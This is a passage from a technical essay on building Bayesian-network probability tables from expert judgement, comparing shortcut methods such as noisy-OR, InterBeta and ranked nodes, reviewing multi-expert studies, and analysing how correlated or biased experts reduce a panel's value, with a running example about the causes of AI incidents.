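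Whichever model they choose, interviewers have to find out which causes interact. Ten causes form 45 pairs, which is too many to ask for a probability for every pair. But an expert can probably go through the list fairly quickly and mark the pairs whose causes are much worse together than separately. The interviewer can then ask for probabilities for only those pairs.

### Interpolating between scenarios

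Other shortcuts start from the effect's probabilities in a few complete scenarios and estimate its probabilities in the scenarios between them. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das argues that experts judge probabilities by imagining how a situation would develop, and get confused if the situation makes no sense to them. His example is a company with very high morale but terrible training and managers.

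Das therefore asks only about compatible combinations. The expert takes one state of one cause, imagines the states of the other causes that would most likely accompany it, and gives the effect's probabilities for that scenario. The expert also gives each cause a weight, and the weights sum to one. For any combination of states y₁, …, yₙ, the probability that the effect is in state x is then

P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) = w₁ × P(x | scenario for y₁) + … + wₙ × P(x | scenario for yₙ)

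In Das's example, three causes with five states each determine a company's efficiency. The expert assesses 15 scenarios instead of 125, or only five if the same scenarios serve for all three causes.

The formula can also fill in the rows that make no sense to the expert, but the results may look strange. If morale has half of the weight, the company with high morale and terrible training and managers has a 0.40 chance of very low efficiency, a 0.40 chance of very high efficiency and only a 0.03 chance of average efficiency. Das thinks that two peaks are appropriate for such a confusing case. Average efficiency seems more likely, but the formula can't produce that result here because it takes a weighted average of two scenarios that each give average efficiency a probability of 0.03.

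Das did not check the method against independently built tables, because such tables rarely exist. He argues instead that the formula matches how people reason, which is to start from known cases and adjust. He may be right, but the formula could then reproduce the mistakes people make when they adjust.

The ranked nodes method is for variables with ordered states, such as low, medium and high. The expert gives each cause a weight, chooses a rule for combining the causes and says how precisely they determine the effect. A program places all the states on a scale from 0 to 1, uses the rule to find the centre of the effect's distribution, and draws a normal curve around it, cut off at 0 and 1. The four rules include a weighted average and a weighted minimum. The weighted minimum keeps the effect low unless all the causes are high, so it could represent a failure that needs several problems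 at once.

Experts have often had to find the weights by trial and error. Laitila and Virtanen (2022) suggest an easier way in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*. The expert names the two most likely states of the effect in scenarios where every cause is at one extreme or the other. A program then works out which rules fit these answers and what range of weights each rule allows, and the expert chooses within that range. If no rule fits, the program shows which answers would have to change.

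Laitila and Virtanen also describe an earlier case study on the reliability of electronic components, in which experts filled in a table by hand and gave contradictory probabilities. The ranked nodes method produced a consistent table with much less work. But any formula of this kind produces a consistent table, even if the probabilities are wrong.

InterBeta interpolates between just two scenarios. It uses the beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.

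1. The expert gives the effect's probabilities when all the causes are in their best states and when all are in their worst.
2. A program fits a beta curve to each of these two answers.
3. Every other row gets a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), usually by averaging the positions of the causes' states. Causes can have different weights.
4. The program mixes the two α's and the two β's in proportion to the score. It cuts the resulting curve into equal slices, one for each state of the effect, and the area of each slice is that state's probability.

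In an example from Barons and colleagues, a household has poor access to shops (0), a good supply of food (1) and a moderate income (0.5), so its score is 0.5. The best case has α = 0.6 and β = 1.2, and the worst has α = 1.6 and β = 0.9. Weighting the two cases equally gives α = 1.1 and β = 1.05, a nearly flat curve that puts roughly a quarter of such households in each of four categories of food security.

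Experts can state the weights in ordinary language, such as "access is 80% as important as supply." The weights don't allow for interactions, so an expert who thinks two problems are much worse together has to score the rows individually, which loses most of the effort saved.

Laitila and Virtanen count the answers each method needs for an effect with three causes, where all four variables have five states. Filling the full table would require 500 answers.

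| Method | Answers | What the expert provides |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-MAX | 48 | Probabilities of the effect for each cause alone |
| Weighted sum | 23 | Probabilities in five compatible scenarios, and weights |
| InterBeta | 11 | Probabilities in the best and worst cases, and weights |
| Ranked nodes | 4 | Weights and a measure of spread, after choosing a rule |

Interpolation and noisy-OR err in opposite directions in the running example. Suppose A, B and C all regard "both problems" and "neither problem" as the natural scenarios, because careless developers tend to have both and careful developers tend to have neither. Das's formula with equal weights then gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.205 for each problem alone, above the experts' average of 0.15.

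| | Both causes | One cause | P(I) | P(R given I) | P(both given I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' averaged table | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.178 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.145 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The shortcuts change the root-cause answer fairly little. But the probability that an incident involved both problems is above 50% with the experts' own table and slightly below 50% with either shortcut.

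### How closely the shortcuts match full tables

Barons and colleagues tested InterBeta on their two studies by using only a few of each expert's answers to calculate a table, then comparing it with the full table the expert had given. One of their measures is the share of probability in a row that would have to move to a different state to match the expert's answer, averaged over all rows. These are the results for food security.

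| What InterBeta used | Error for the five experts | Error for their average |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst cases only | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.23 |
| … and a weight for each cause | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.11 |
| … and a weight for each state | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.09 |
| … and a score for each row | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.07 |

Adding one weight per cause halved the error for the average table, and more detailed weights helped much less. Income mattered far more than the other two causes, so treating all three alike led to some very large errors. For example, Expert A thought 79% of households with high incomes, poor access and a poor supply of food would be in the most secure category, but InterBeta gave a figure of only 26% with equal weights.

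For the honey bee table, InterBeta with a weight for each cause had errors of 0.01 to 0.11. An older interpolation method, Cain's, had errors of 0.01 to 0.04 but needed five of the table's eight rows.

These results are close to a best case, because the researchers chose the weights that made InterBeta fit each full table as well as possible. An expert who hadn't filled in the table would have to guess the weights.

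Blomaard and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare InterBeta with other methods. Their largest table, on sea ice, came from a model of threats to polar bears. A team of eight experts had set its 288 probabilities by consensus. The comparison included functional interpolation, in which the expert fills in a row for every combination of the causes' best and worst states. The table below gives each method's Kullback–Leibler divergence and how often its most likely state for the effect matched the experts'.

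| Method | Answers | Divergence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst cases only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta with a weight for each cause | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta with a score for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation (beta curves) | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

InterBeta with a weight for each cause seems to offer the best trade-off between effort and accuracy. It needs 96% fewer answers than the full table, but it still got the most likely state wrong in about a quarter of the rows. Extra questions didn't always help. When Blomaard and colleagues added a middle scenario to the best and worst cases, the divergence rose from 0.23 to 1.03.

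Functional interpolation did better when Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang evaluated it for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors when they operate hazardous systems. They compared it with ranked nodes, Cain's method and two others. According to Blomaard and colleagues, functional interpolation handled strong influences and uncertainty best, while Cain's method and the two others had trouble representing the combined influence of several factors.

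This is likely because functional interpolation includes all the extreme combinations, so an expert can say directly that two problems are much worse together. Human error also seems closer to AI incidents than sea ice does, which is a reason to give this evaluation some weight. But if every cause has only two states, the extreme combinations make up the whole table, so functional interpolation saves the expert no work.

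Experts may find the best and worst cases hard to judge, because few have seen an AI system released with everything wrong and perhaps none has seen one with everything right. Blomaard and colleagues propose a variant called ExtraBeta, in which experts choose a fairly good and a fairly bad scenario that they know something about. In tests on real and simulated tables, many such pairs worked about as well as the extremes, as long as the two scenarios had clearly different outcomes. If one cause dominated, pairs worked better when that cause was at its best in one scenario and at its worst in the other.

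These comparisons all treat the experts' full tables as the truth. Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a calculated table might sometimes be more accurate than one that experts fill in completely, because experts get tired and careless. This is plausible, but testing it would require questions with known answers. Blomaard and colleagues recommend having separate groups of experts use the different methods.

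Experts could also correct a calculated table, but they may not do so. Hassall and colleagues wrote a program that drafts a table from the weight of each cause and the direction of its effect, which the expert can then edit. Barons and colleagues report that users mostly accepted the drafts because they lacked the time or confidence to change them. The drafts can be far off. For a two-state effect, the program's default range runs from 0 to 1, so equal weights for R and G would give a probability of 0 with neither problem, 0.5 with one and 1 with both, and A, B and C would have to change every row.

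### Combining experts before or after filling the table

An organiser with several experts can average their few answers and calculate one table, or calculate a table for each expert and then average the tables. Barons and colleagues found no clear difference between the two. In the honey bee study, with a weight for each cause, the divergence from the experts' averaged table was 0.006 when they averaged the answers and 0.005 when they averaged the calculated tables.

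The order also matters little in the running example. When both problems are present, applying noisy-OR to each expert's own answers gives 0.33 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.18 for C. These average 0.28, while averaging first gave 0.27. Both figures are far below 0.40, so the assumption about how causes combine has a much larger effect than the order.

The order of averaging and applying noisy-OR can matter a great deal when experts disagree more strongly. Suppose one expert thinks that rewarded shortcuts alone cause an incident with probability 0.9 and that monitoring gaps do nothing, while another thinks the reverse, and both put the leak at zero. Applying noisy-OR to each expert's numbers gives 0.90 for both problems together, so averaging afterward also gives 0.90. Averaging first gives 0.45 for each problem alone, and noisy-OR then gives only 0.70 for the two together.

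Calculating each expert's table first is therefore safer. It takes only a little more computing, and each expert can check their own complete table. With ExtraBeta, it is the only option if the experts chose different scenarios.

Barons and colleagues also found that InterBeta matched the experts' average about equally well whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance, and they suggest that organisers who use it may not need seed questions. That doesn't follow, because InterBeta could closely match an average that is inaccurate. Organisers still need seed questions to find out which experts to trust.

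## Reports from networks built with many experts

Most people who build a Bayesian network work closely with one expert or a handful, even if they intend it for wide use. In *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (2012), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues describe a rare attempt to find out whether experts elsewhere would give the same probabilities. Those experts gave different numbers but mostly agreed about which should be larger.

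### Swine fever in seven countries

One team was building a network to help vets recognise classical swine fever, a contagious disease whose early signs are easily mistaken for those of other conditions. The network had 32 variables and more than 1,100 probabilities, all from one Dutch expert. Because the network was meant for vets across the European Union, the team put some of the same questions to 38 pig experts in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland.

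Each question described a pig in ordinary veterinary language and appeared beside the kind of scale the oncologists had used. In four questions, the team asked how likely a pig in the early stages of swine fever was to have the tear marks that come with conjunctivitis if it had no other infection, a respiratory infection, an intestinal infection, or both. In two more, they asked how likely a pig was to snivel with and without an infection of the upper airways. Six other questions gave similar results.

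| | Dutch expert | Average of the others | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, no other infection | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Tear marks, intestinal infection | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Tear marks, respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 1.00 |
| Tear marks, both infections | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| Snivelling, airway infection | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.26 to 1.00 |
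| Snivelling, no airway infection | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.96 |

The team also divided the scale into tenths and found which tenth held the most answers to each question. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, an earlier account by the same researchers, reports that this tenth held only 27% to 47% of the answers and never included the Dutch expert's. Both of the Dutch expert's numbers for snivelling were lower than anyone else's.

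These differences would matter to a vet. By the Dutch numbers, snivelling is 20 times as likely with an airway infection as without one, which makes it strong evidence of infection. By the other experts' averages it is only about 2.5 times as likely.

One country accounts for some of the spread. Its experts gave tear marks an average probability of 0.21 for a pig with no other infection, while the averages in the other five countries ran from 0.56 to 0.75. They said their country had no swine fever, so they may have been guessing. A moderator also translated the questions for them, and a native speaker who later heard the recording thought the translation was inaccurate. Van der Gaag and colleagues suspect that these experts gave the probability of *not* finding tear marks. The experts' averages are evidence against this, because they rise from 0.21 with no other infection to 0.43 with both,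 and probabilities of not finding tear marks should fall. The evidence is weak, though, because the averages come from only five or six people.

The Dutch expert had worked on the network for more than two years, could ask about anything unclear, and had learned to treat whatever a question left out as unknown. The others may have assumed whatever was normal in their own experience. Housing, feed and the general health of pigs may also differ between countries, so some conflicting answers could each be right. The team had no counts of tear marks in infected pigs, so it could not tell whose numbers were most accurate.

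The experts agreed much more about the order of the probabilities. The team expected from general veterinary knowledge that tear marks would be least likely in pigs with no other infection, more likely with an intestinal infection, more likely still with a respiratory one, and most likely with both. Of the 29 experts who answered all four questions with numbers, 18 gave probabilities in that order. For snivelling, 28 of 29 experts gave a higher probability for pigs with an airway infection than for pigs without one.

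Four different numbers in random order would pass the first test only one time in 24, so 18 of 29 is a good result. The experts also answered the questions in a different order, so they could not pass by raising their answers each time. But the test accepted ties, so an expert who answered 0.75 to all four questions would have passed. The Dutch expert's answers include two ties.

### Using an order that everyone accepts

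Van der Gaag and colleagues recommend first agreeing with the experts on the order of related probabilities, then asking for the numbers in that order. This prevents accidental reversals, such as the six cases in which an expert moved in the right direction between questions but went too far or not far enough. However, an interviewer who enforces the order can no longer use violations of it to detect misunderstood questions.

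Experts A, B and C already agree on part of an order. All three think an incident is most likely with both causes and least likely with neither, and they disagree only about the two rows in between. In symbols,

P(I | both) ≥ P(I | R only) ≥ P(I | neither)

P(I | both) ≥ P(I | G only) ≥ P(I | neither)

Neither line settles whether R alone is more dangerous than G alone.

If every expert's answers respect an order, averaging the rows preserves it, whether the organiser uses the linear or the logarithmic pool. If some experts break the order, the average can break it too. In the swine fever study, most of the experts put the probabilities of tear marks with no other infection and with an intestinal infection in the right order, but the averages, 0.58 and 0.56 respectively, were slightly reversed.

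An organiser can fix this with least squares, by replacing the numbers with the nearest set in which no rows are out of order. If only two neighbouring rows are reversed, both become their average, which here is 0.57. The organiser can also repair one person's answers this way before pooling. For example, the only expert who got the snivelling question the wrong way round gave 0.40 with an airway infection and 0.50 without, and both would become 0.45.

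As with incoherent answers, the repair cannot increase the total squared error if the true probabilities follow the order, but it can if they don't.

For this reason, an organiser should impose only the parts of the order that everyone accepts. If the organiser sided with A and required R alone to be at least as dangerous as G alone, B's answers of 0.05 and 0.30 would both become 0.175, which would erase B's main disagreement with A.

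Because R and G are independent, the agreed order is enough to conclude that observing an incident cannot make R less probable, and that removing either cause cannot raise the overall probability of an incident.

The order still allows for R preventing some incidents, so deciding whether R caused a particular incident requires a further assumption, such as monotonicity.

The order also puts only loose limits on the size of the effects. Suppose the organiser uses the pooled probability of 0.5 for each cause and keeps the agreed values of 0.40 for the row with both causes and 0.01 for the row with neither. If the middle rows can take any values the order allows, the answer to the root-cause query can range from 0.50 to 0.98. Restricting each middle row to the range of the experts' own answers, 0.05 to 0.30, narrows this to between 0.59 and 0.92. The organiser could report that narrower range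 and use any remaining interview time on the two middle rows.

### Ninety-nine views of an airport

The swine fever team compared its experts' numbers but did not combine them. Farr and colleagues combined their 99 survey responses about airports in two ways, and averaging the respondents' probability tables gave noticeably different results from averaging the outputs of their separate networks.

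| Variable | Tables averaged | Outputs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Effective communication | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Good visual elements of communication | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Simple route | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Good environmental factors | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Good human factors | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Effective wayfinding | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Averaging each number separately loses any connection between a respondent's answers, as with A's and B's tables. For example, people who think airports have good signs may also think signs matter more.

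Farr, Mengersen and colleagues, in *Combining opinions for use in Bayesian Networks*, tried their measurement error model on the last three variables, which are human factors, environmental factors and wayfinding itself. The model starts from the outputs of each respondent's network. On the log-odds scale, the expected output of respondent i for variable j is

μⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the consensus for that variable and εᵢⱼ is the respondent's own deviation from it. A further term allows for random scatter. A respondent's three deviations can be related, so someone who is optimistic about human factors may also be optimistic about wayfinding. The model can therefore use answers about one variable to improve its estimate for another.

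The model gave nearly the same results as averaging. For human factors, it gave 0.715, compared with 0.708 for either kind of averaging. For environmental factors, it gave 0.759, compared with 0.768. For wayfinding, the model and the averaged outputs both gave about 0.755, and the averaged tables gave 0.752. The model's results were also similar to the averaged outputs with only 15 randomly chosen respondents. Pooling tables instead of outputs made a far larger difference in the full network, where pooled tables gave 0.81 and pooled outputs gave 0.75.

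The model adds a measure of uncertainty. In the row with R only, A, B and C answered 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. A simplified version of the model, with normal errors on the log-odds scale, gives a central estimate of 0.12, the same as the logarithmic pool, but a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.66. If 99 experts had given answers with the same centre and spread, the range would be 0.10 to 0.14.

That narrow range is only right if the experts' errors are independent. If all 99 experts shared a mistaken theory, the range would be just as narrow and could easily miss the truth. Farr and colleagues warn that their experts may all be biased, so the range may understate the uncertainty.

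The assumption of one true probability is also doubtful here. Farr and colleagues gave all the respondents equal weight because they considered wayfinding a personal experience. If they are right, much of the spread in the answers is real variation between travellers rather than error.

Another problem is that the deviations don't follow the diagram as the researchers intended. In the diagram, human and environmental factors are separate causes of wayfinding. Separate causes of a common effect, such as R and G, are independent until the effect is known, and then usually become dependent. The researchers instead made the deviations for the two causes independent once the deviation for wayfinding is known. This probably matters little for the averages, which barely moved, but it undermines the claim that the model reflects the network's structure.

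The method is also hard to extend to all 49 variables. The model would need 49 averages and 107 measures of precision, which Farr and colleagues consider infeasible with 99 respondents.

The two ways of pooling gave opposite results for men and women. With averaged tables, the probability of good human factors was 0.78 for women and 0.84 for men. With averaged outputs, it was 0.74 for women and 0.68 for men. Farr and colleagues treat both pairs of figures as evidence of how the groups differ, but the first pair is what all 99 respondents believed about female and male travellers. The second is what the 46 women and 53 men among them believed about travellers in general. Someone analysing a survey of AI researchers could easily make the same mistake, by confusing what a company's staff think about AI systems with what everyone thinks about that company's systems.

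### Operator errors in nuclear plants

Analysts of nuclear safety need to know how likely a control-room crew is to make a particular mistake, for example when time is short and a display is misleading. Podofillini and Dang (2013) combine several experts' estimates of such probabilities in *A Bayesian approach to treat expert-elicited probabilities in human reliability analysis*. Unlike the wayfinding model, their method allows the true probability to vary under the same nominal conditions and separates this variation from the differences between experts.

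The variation has several sources. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) point out in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* that one crew may fail at a task that another crew completes in the same situation. A label such as "misleading indications" also covers many different displays.

The two kinds of variation are hard to separate. Suppose three experts, each thinking of a different plant, put the probability of an error at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The base-10 logarithms of these estimates have a variance of 1. If experts are typically wrong by a factor of about three, their errors contribute 0.25 of that variance and real differences between plants contribute the other 0.75. If they are typically wrong by a factor of ten, their errors could explain all of it. The analyst cannot tell which is true from the three estimates alone and needs other information about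 how accurate the experts are.

This approach would suit A and B if their 0.8 and 0.2 for R describe their own companies. It would give a range of probabilities across companies instead of a compromise that might be wrong for both.

Podofillini and Dang demonstrated their method on a numerical example, not in a working plant. In *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification* (2015), Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang show how combined estimates could fill a table in a small network. The table has 12 rows, which give the probability of an error for each combination of the quality of the controls (four states) and the complexity of the task (three states). The analyst combines the experts' answers for the four most extreme rows, called anchors, and interpolates the rest. The researchers admit that this is difficult to validate, since "anything goes within the anchors".

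In *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses* (2014), Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang built a network for actions that make an accident worse, such as when operators stopped the emergency injection of cooling water at Three Mile Island in 1979. They used a database of 26 such events to choose the rules and weights that filled the network's 94 rows. The probabilities in the database fell within the network's 90% ranges, although the network did worse at the extremes.

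The researchers say that this comparison does not validate the network, because they used the same events to build it. The database is also a weak standard because an analyst assigned its probabilities by judging how strongly each situation encouraged the error, not by counting how often crews made it. All 26 events also involved an error, so they cannot be used to estimate how often crews in similar situations acted correctly.

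Using a network in practice does not solve this problem. Even if vets used the swine fever network for years, and airport managers did the same with the wayfinding network, a wrong probability could go unnoticed unless someone recorded the outcomes and compared them with the predictions.

Nuclear analysts can watch crews handle simulated accidents. Two large studies, one international and one American, compared the crews' behaviour with the predictions of human reliability methods. Greco and colleagues report that the crews varied considerably in how fast they worked through the procedures and sometimes in which procedures they used. In most established methods, however, even the uncertainty ranges come mainly from expert judgement.

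Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2023), in *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment*, combined experts' estimates with simulator results and examined how much biased estimates would affect the result. They tested the method on artificial data before applying it to errors described in the literature. Levine, in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, went further, checking Bayesian networks against the operating experience of German nuclear plants and then against simulator data from the American study.

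Simulators are hard to use for estimating very small probabilities, because a few dozen runs would probably include no failures at all if the true probability were 0.001. They could still be used to test the order of some rows. If crews often fail with a misleading display and seldom with a clear one, a few dozen runs of each may be enough to show the difference.

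## How much experts with shared information and interests add

Adding experts to a panel does little to improve its average if they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers at different AI developers read many of the same papers and may have trained together or worked at the same firms, so A, B and C could easily be wrong in the same way. They may also share an interest in the answer, and averaging cannot remove a bias they all have.

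### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each is right on average, with an error variance of σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. This is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always err together. The sum of the estimates has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², so

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

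The average of k independent experts has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu credit this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Six experts with r = 0.5 are worth 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7, independent experts. As n grows, k approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of experts is worth more than two independent ones.

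| Experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Each expert's error has a shared part, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². The limit exists because averaging shrinks only the private part.

Shared evidence is one source of correlation between experts' errors. Suppose six experts each estimate a rate from 20 cases, of which ten are famous cases that all six have seen and ten are cases that no other expert has seen. The errors of any two experts then have a correlation of 0.5, and the average of the six estimates is as accurate as an estimate from about 34 cases. An organiser who asked the experts to list their cases and counted each one once would have 70 cases, and an estimate with about half the variance of the average.

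A shared error also doesn't show up in the spread of the experts' answers, so organisers need questions with known answers to measure how correlated the errors are. For 99 experts on the row with R only, the wayfinding team's model would give a range of 0.10 to 0.14. With a correlation of 0.5, the range should be about 0.02 to 0.5.

### Correlations in real panels

Broomell and Budescu list some high correlations from earlier studies. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The figures were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Not all of these can be used directly in the formula, because estimates can be correlated without their errors being correlated. Two nearly perfect forecasters would agree almost completely because both would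 be close to the truth.

Broomell and Budescu also model why experts' estimates are correlated. They treat each estimate as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence, plus noise. Estimates are more correlated when experts weight the evidence similarly and when the pieces of evidence are themselves correlated. If one expert relied entirely on incident reports and another entirely on safety tests, their estimates would still be as correlated as the reports and the tests, apart from noise. Noise lowers the correlation, so experts may look independent only because their estimates are careless.

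Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, measured correlations between experts' errors in 45 panels with seed questions. Summarising the results in *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts*, Wilson and Farrow (2018) report that at least one pair of experts had a correlation above 0.67 in 93% of the panels and above 0.95 in 73%.

These figures describe the most similar pair in each panel, and ten experts form 45 pairs, so chance alone can produce a high correlation. If ten independent experts answered ten questions with normally distributed errors, about half of such panels would contain a pair with a correlation above 0.67. But chance should produce strong negative correlations just as often, and only 16% of the panels had a pair below −0.67. So the positive correlations are mostly real, though these percentages don't show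 how large a typical one is.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) gives a better idea of how correlated experts typically are. It covers 698 experts in 40 panels of at least ten, and measures where each true answer fell in each expert's probability distribution. These positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If errors are about equally correlated, an average panel of 17 is worth about 2.4 independent experts, and no panel, however large, could be worth more than 2.6. The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the truth.

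A single panel rarely provides enough data to estimate the correlations between its experts' errors well. Williams and colleagues report pairwise error correlations of −0.63, −0.02 and 0.68 for the three consultants in the motor neurone disease trial. Because the consultants answered only ten questions, a 95% range for the 0.68 correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.92.

### When the correction goes wrong

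Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a Bayesian model that takes the correlations into account. For two experts whose estimates have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a decision-maker with no prior opinion, the first expert's weight is

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and the second expert's weight is 1 − w₁. Suppose one expert thinks that 100 of 1,000 systems will have an incident, with a standard deviation of 20, and another thinks 150, with a standard deviation of 40.

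| Correlation | Weights | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 110 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 83 | 18 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate is lower than both experts' estimates. If the two experts tend to err in the same direction, and the second errs by more, the second expert's higher answer suggests that both are too high. The second expert's weight is negative whenever r is greater than σ₁/σ₂. Wilson and Farrow show that beyond this point, the model becomes *more* confident as the second expert becomes less sure.

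This reasoning is valid if the organiser knows the correlation exactly, but an estimate from ten questions could easily be 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.4. Wilson and Farrow compared Winkler's model with Cooke's classical model, which ignores correlations, on three panels. The table shows how many true answers fell inside each method's 90% ranges.

| Panel | Highest correlation between two experts | Winkler's model | Classical model |
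|---|---|---|---|
| "Return1" | 0.38 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Flange leaks | 0.84 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Space debris | 0.98 | 1 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Winkler's model was badly overconfident in the two panels where correlation mattered most. It did better at single best guesses. Across the 45 panels, either Winkler's model or another method that includes correlations gave the best predictions in 60% to 75% of cases, depending on the measure of error. But these were two of the four methods compared, so one of them would have come first half the time by chance. The test also set the correlations using the same questions it scored.

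Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, group experts who gave similar answers to the seed questions, which avoids estimating every correlation. Their program combines the experts within each group, then combines the groups. On panels from the same collection, it gave medians similar to the classical model's but wider ranges, which were better calibrated and less informative. The program also corrects for each expert's past overconfidence, so the better calibration may not come entirely from the grouping.

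Merrick, van Dorp and Singh estimated the dependence between judgments from the experts' answers in a risk assessment for Washington State's ferries. This is useful when there are no seed questions, but answers alone cannot show whether experts agree because they are all right or because they share a mistake.

A cautious organiser could leave the weights alone and use a rough average correlation, perhaps 0.4, only to widen the final range.

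### Estimates shaped by an interest

An employer's or profession's interests can also shape an estimate. Hartley and French list pressures that may cause bias, including conflicts of interest, fear of being an outlier, worry about being held accountable later, and competition among experts. If such a pressure shifts everyone's estimate by b, the expected squared error of the average is b² plus the variance in the formula above. Adding experts reduces the variance but not b².

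A department's wish to avoid blame could distort the answer to the root-cause query more than a whole company's wish to look safe, because the effect of a bias depends on which probabilities it changes. Suppose every expert wants AI systems to look safe and halves all four probabilities of an incident in the table. The answer doesn't change, because the halving cancels out in Bayes' rule. But suppose the experts all work on monitoring and, to avoid blaming it, lower the averaged probability of an incident for a system with only a monitoring gap from 0.15 to 0.05. The probability that training rewarded shortcuts, given an incident, then rises from 0.77 to 0.90.

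Direct measurements of this kind of bias seem to be scarce, and the motor neurone disease trial shows why it is hard to detect. All three consultants had helped develop or study the new test whose performance they were estimating. Even so, Expert 1 was much more confident than Expert 2 that it would beat the existing test. But there was no outsider to compare them with, and the seed questions could not reveal any favouritism towards the new test. Williams and colleagues had to base those questions on existing methods of diagnosis because the consultants had helped collect all the data on the new test's performance. AI developers' control over incident evidence could cause the same difficulty.

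### Anonymity, scoring and mixed panels

Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to agree with a respected colleague. But Wilson and Farrow point out that anonymity also makes it harder for panellists to judge who is likely to share whose errors. If three similar answers come from three former members of one research group, the other panellists should count them as little more than one, but they can't if they don't know about the connection. The organiser could label each answer with a type of employer, though in a small panel this might identify the person. Discussion may not help much either. In an experiment by Hanea and colleagues, which Wilson and Farrow describe, the correlations between experts changed little after group discussion.

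The organiser also has to keep employees' answers from their employers, because anonymity within the panel doesn't protect someone whose manager can ask to see the answers.

The questionnaire can create shared errors. Wilson and Farrow give the example of asking people whether British road deaths are above or below 10,000 a year and then asking for the number. Most people's answers will be too close to 10,000. Giving experts the questions in different orders is an easy way to keep them from all making the same mistake.

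Scoring can correct a bias if it shows up in the answers to the seed questions. If a company's staff regularly estimate half as many incidents as occur, the organiser can double their estimates. Hartley and French make this kind of correction, though they acknowledge the objection that an adjusted forecast no longer belongs to the expert. The correction also can't remove a bias that appears only in answers to the real questions, when people know that the answers could embarrass their employer.

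A panel that mixes insiders and outsiders seems more promising. Suppose five insiders' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, so the variance of their average is 0.60σ². Adding a sixth insider reduces it only to 0.58σ². Adding an outsider with twice the error variance, but independent errors, reduces it to 0.47σ² if everyone has equal weight. With equal weights, the sixth insider is the better choice only if the outsider's error variance is more than six times an insider's.

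Large professions can still dominate a mixed panel. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes a panel of seven engineering consultants, two utility engineers and two academics. The analysis groups them by profession because people with similar backgrounds are likely to give more correlated answers. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 within a profession and 0.2 between professions. The 11 experts are then worth about 2.4 independent experts if each person has equal weight, and about 2.6 if each profession has equal weight. Weighting professions equally adds little precision, but it would also reduce the effect of any bias the consultants share, by cutting their combined weight from seven elevenths to one third.

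Cooke's data give a reason not to choose experts just because they disagree. In panels whose members' medians were less often on the same side of the truth, individual experts tended to be better calibrated, but the average of the medians tended to have a larger percentage error. A few very large errors dominate the percentage-error results, so they may have little bearing on probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Cooke recommends looking for better experts rather than more of them.

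### Company staff and outside experts

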